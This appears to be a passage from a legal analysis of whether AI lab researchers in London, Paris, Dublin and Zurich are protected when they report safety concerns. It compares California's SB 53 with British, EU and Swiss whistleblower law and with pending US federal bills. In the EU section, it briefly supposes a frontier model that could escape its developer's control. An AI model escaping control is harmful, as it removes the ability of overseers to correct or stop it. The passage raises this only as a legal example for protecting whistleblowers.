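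The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Mayer Brown, it held that a clause choosing California law brings in all of that law, including the presumption that the state's statutes don't govern conduct elsewhere, unless the contract provides otherwise. Each statute therefore keeps its geographical limits. The employee in *BioSkryb*, the North Carolina case, did better with a California clause because the statute he relied on, section 16600.5, expressly covers contracts signed anywhere. SB 53 has no such wording.

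The ruling also weakens the Institute for Law & AI's suggestion that SB 53 covers employees whose contracts are governed by California law. Under the reasoning in *Saberin*, a London researcher with such a contract would still have to show that the Legislature meant the act to cover the job.

The court left room for contracts that provide otherwise, but did not have to decide what wording would be enough. I would expect a clause to need to name the statute and deal with geography directly. A company could promise, for example, to treat the researcher as a covered employee under sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, wherever the researcher works and wherever the company makes its decisions. A careful lawyer for the researcher would also ask for:

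- the San Francisco parent's signature, if a British subsidiary is the employer
- protection for reports to British regulators, which SB 53 leaves out
- a right to damages, which section 1107.1 does not clearly give
- the same burden of proof as in section 1107.1(g).

These would be contractual rights. The parties can't agree to give California's Labor Commissioner power over a job in London. Few researchers have enough bargaining power to get these rights written into their contracts.

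A clause choosing California law would not take away any of the researcher's British rights. Under section 204 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, it does not matter which country's law governs the contract, and section 203 generally prevents employees from signing away the act's protections. Under the European Union's Rome I Regulation on contracts, an employer and employee may choose another country's law, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work.

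### Britain

Parliament added Britain's whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act in 1998, as Part IVA. They cover workers in every industry, including some contractors and agency staff. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The most relevant here are a breach of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety.

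The second requires no breach of law and no minimum number of victims. A researcher who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people would die. But the act requires that the danger has happened, is happening or is "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2004), a case about redundancies, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely", in the part of the section on legal obligations, means more probable than not. That could be a problem for a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. The researcher can reply that only the danger has to be likely, not the injury, and that a 5% chance of mass death already endangers people. I find that persuasive, but SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" fits this kind of warning better.

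Under section 43B(2), the breach can happen in any country and be of any country's law. British law could therefore protect the London researcher for reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, even if a California court held that SB 53 did not.

#### Who may receive the report

The employer is the easiest recipient. A worker can also report to another organization if the problem is mainly that organization's conduct or legal responsibility. That should cover the researcher's warning to the San Francisco manager even if a British subsidiary is the employer, because the parent trained the model. Unlike SB 53, the act doesn't require that manager to have a safety role or authority over the researcher.

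For reports made outside the company, the act favors those to "prescribed persons", meaning regulators and others on an official list, each of whom covers particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's subjects and that the information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, whose subjects include dangers to the public from people's work. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is not known to be on the list.

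California's Attorney General is not a prescribed person, so a report to that office must meet stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have gone to the employer or a prescribed person first, or have a good reason not to, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. Section 43H drops this last requirement if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A well-founded warning of mass casualties should qualify, and telling the official who enforces SB 53 would probably be reasonable.

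#### What a worker can win, and where the act applies

In Britain, dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it. SB 53's test is easier for the employee to meet, because the report only has to be a contributing factor. Compensation in Britain has no upper limit, and the employee can ask for interim relief within seven days of dismissal, which can keep wages coming until the hearing. The tribunal can order reinstatement, but the employer can refuse and pay more compensation instead.

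Like SB 53, the Employment Rights Act leaves its geographical reach to the courts. Parliament repealed the main section on work abroad in 1999 without replacing it. In *Lawson v. Serco* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the right not to be unfairly dismissed normally belongs to people who are working in Great Britain when their employer dismisses them. Employees who travel constantly count as working where they are based, so an airline pilot based at Heathrow was protected. Employees who live and work abroad qualify only in exceptional cases, such as a foreign correspondent posted overseas by a British newspaper or staff in what amounts to a British enclave. Stephen Lawson, a security supervisor at a Royal Air Force base on Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, qualified because the base was such an enclave.

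The London researcher is a typical example of someone who meets this test, no matter which company is the employer or where the decision was made. A San Francisco employee who is only visiting London would probably not meet it.

The San Francisco manager may be harder to sue personally. Workers can usually sue colleagues who retaliate against them, but in *Foreign and Commonwealth Office v. Bamieh* (2019) the Court of Appeal rejected such claims against colleagues serving in Kosovo, because their relationship with the whistleblower there was not closely enough connected to Britain. The claim against the employer would usually matter more, since the employer is better able to pay damages.

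### The European Union

Directive 2019/1937 requires every EU country to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, data protection and public health. Member countries carry it out through their own statutes. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, so it protects many of the groups that California's Legislature removed from SB 53.

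Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of that act since August 2, 2026. The delays to the act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and did not change Article 87.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so in principle a danger that breaks no rule falls outside it. Two things narrow that gap:

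- The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule as a breach, even if it is technically lawful.
- The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, a term that includes serious harm to public health and safety. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

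A researcher in Paris can therefore report the company for failing to mitigate a systemic risk if they think it ignored evidence that its model could escape. This is harder to argue if the company does not plan to offer the model in the EU, because the AI Act's duties depend mostly on putting a model on the EU market.

The directive sets only a minimum, and some countries go further. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers danger to anyone's health or safety in much the same words as the British act, and French law covers threats to the public interest. Staff in Dublin and Paris who warn about lawful but dangerous conduct therefore have better protection than the directive requires.

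An employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national ones. It protects people who go public in narrower circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

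California's Attorney General does not count as an authority under the directive, so the directive does not protect an employee who reports only to that office. The employee could gain protection by also sending the report to the AI Office, but would still risk punishment for the California report.

The directive's burden of proof is more favorable to employees than SB 53's in one respect. Once employees show that they made a protected report and suffered some harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons. Under SB 53 (section 1107.1), employees must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

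### Switzerland

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had research staff in Zurich. Switzerland is outside the European Union and has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Its parliament rejected one in 2020.

Swiss courts judge whistleblowing by the duty of loyalty that employees owe under the Code of Obligations. An employee should normally tell the employer first, may go to the authorities if the employer does nothing, and may go public only as a last resort. Dismissal for a justified warning can be abusive, but it still ends the job, and compensation cannot exceed six months' pay. A warning about a danger that breaks no law might qualify for protection, but the researcher would rely on general principles rather than a definition like SB 53's.

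Reporting to California authorities could also be a crime for staff in Switzerland. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code prohibits disclosing a business secret to a foreign authority or company. The secret must have enough connection to Switzerland, and test results that belong to a San Francisco parent company might not. Still, a researcher in Zurich should get legal advice before sending documents to California authorities.

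### How the laws compare

| Law | Warning of catastrophe when no one has broken a law | Report to California's Attorney General | Report to a regulator where the employee works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if it covers the job | Protected if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk | Protected | Not protected |
| Britain | Protected if danger to health or safety is likely | Protected on stricter conditions | Protected if the regulator is on the list for that subject |
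| EU directive | Protected only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule; some countries go further | Not protected | Protected |
| Switzerland | Possibly protected, usually after a warning to the employer | Doubtful, and possibly a crime | Possibly protected, usually after a warning to the employer |

Even if a court applied SB 53 worldwide, a researcher in Paris who reported only to the EU's AI Office would have no claim under section 1107.1, because the "federal authority" in the act's list of recipients can hardly mean a European one. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying whose government, but the report must concern a violation of American federal, state or local law. Section 1102.5 also did not protect Tayo Daramola in Montreal.

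A company could argue that the omission of foreign regulators from the list shows that SB 53 does not protect staff worldwide, since legislators who wanted to protect staff in Paris would probably have let them warn a French or European regulator. The argument is fair but not very strong, because the drafters did not include every obvious recipient. The list also omits California's own Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports.

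The researcher in Paris could report to both the AI Office and a manager with authority over them. The second report is the kind SB 53 protects. The company might then say it punished the researcher only for reporting to the AI Office, and under SB 53 the researcher would have to show that the report to the manager also contributed to the punishment.

### Is there a real conflict with California law?

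If a California court held that SB 53 covered the London researcher, the company could still argue that British law should govern instead. The court would then apply the three-step test from *Sullivan*, which can end in a comparison of the two jurisdictions' interests.

Most differences between SB 53 and British law would not produce a true conflict. A company can obey SB 53 in London without breaking British law, because British law doesn't require companies to punish whistleblowers. If British law already protects a warning, Britain has little interest in stopping California from protecting it too.

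The overlap also weakens one reason for the presumption against applying state law outside the state. In Anderson's case, the court worried that California's compensation act would eliminate whatever remedy Alaska provided. SB 53 does not replace any foreign remedy, so a researcher could use both laws, though a judge would not award the same lost pay twice.

A conflict is more likely when the other country has deliberately left a report unprotected. Britain's conditions for protecting reports to outsiders balance public safety against an employer's confidentiality. If a researcher sent the company's secrets to California's Attorney General without meeting those conditions, Britain could claim an interest in letting the employer dismiss the researcher. California would also have a strong interest, because its officials need the information to enforce its law. If a manager in San Francisco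 had ordered the dismissal, I think California's interest would usually prevail.

Switzerland is the hardest case because, if Swiss law makes a disclosure a crime, a California order protecting the person who made it would directly undercut Swiss criminal law. Remedies could also conflict, even in Britain. A tribunal there can't force an employer to take someone back, but an injunction under SB 53 might.

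Foreign protection also weakens the employee's main argument. In *Ward*, the California Supreme Court widened its test partly because a narrower one would have left flight crews unprotected by any state's law. British law already covers the London researcher, so a California judge has less reason to extend SB 53 to them. This objection is weaker for a researcher in Zurich.

### The federal whistleblower bill

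The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect workers throughout the AI industry. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no progress after the bill's referral to a Senate committee that day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Congress had not enacted the protections by early December 2026.

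Inside the United States, the bill would be stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It would cover contractors and former employees, whatever their duties, and protect reports to members of Congress. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. The bill would also protect reports of less severe dangers. Sayidali and colleagues contrast its "substantial and specific danger" standard with SB 53's requirement of a catastrophic risk.

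The bill does have a drafting problem, though. It protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the whistleblower nonprofit AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. They add that a company could defend itself by citing any response, even a cosmetic one.

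The bill would probably not help the London researcher. It does not mention work abroad. It defines an employer as someone "engaged in commerce or an industry or activity affecting commerce" who pays the worker, and in *Arabian American Oil* the Supreme Court held that broad references to commerce did not extend Title VII overseas. At the second step of the federal test, a court would probably place the claim where the job is, because the bill's ban covers "the terms and conditions of employment", the same words as in Sarbanes-Oxley. If so, a decision made in San Francisco would not help. It would also be difficult to sue a parent company when a British subsidiary runs the payroll, because the bill requires the employer to be the one who pays the worker.

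The list of recipients is broader. It includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could be read to include a British or European one. But Gitau and colleagues think even state regulators and attorneys general need to be added, so relying on that reading would be risky. They also recommend covering breaches of state AI laws. The bill protects reports of danger and of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, but the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. It would therefore not protect an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53's publication rules.

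The bill contains no clause on state law, so it would leave SB 53 in place. A company could easily obey both, since each only forbids punishing whistleblowers.

### Bills that could displace SB 53

Other proposals in 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. The first was U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", except laws of general applicability and rules on what happens after a model's release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could preempt three state laws on frontier developers, including California's.

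It is less clear that the draft would displace the whistleblower sections. A company would argue that section 1107.1 is not a law of general applicability because it applies only to frontier developers. An employee would answer that the draft defines development as acts such as training a model and evaluating it before release, and that firing someone is not one of them. The employee's reading seems better to me. Section 1102.5 should remain in force under either reading, because it covers every industry.

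The draft also protects whistleblowers, again without saying where the protections apply. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would make leading state rules on retaliation "nationwide standards". This could leave staff abroad worse off. If a court held that Congress had displaced section 1107.1, the London researcher would lose an argument based on a decision made in San Francisco and gain a federal law that probably does not apply outside the United States.

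Trahan and Obernolte followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which reached committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, reports that the act would override state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary named SB 53 among the laws affected. SB 53's ban on retaliation would seem to survive this version, but its protection for reporting breaches of the transparency rules would be of little use once the state could no longer enforce them. The ban also protects warnings of catastrophic danger, which would not depend on those rules.

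*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. By December, the main proposals had moved away from overriding state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and found that none would preempt stronger state laws. None of the three had become law by December 4, so for now federal law leaves SB 53 intact.
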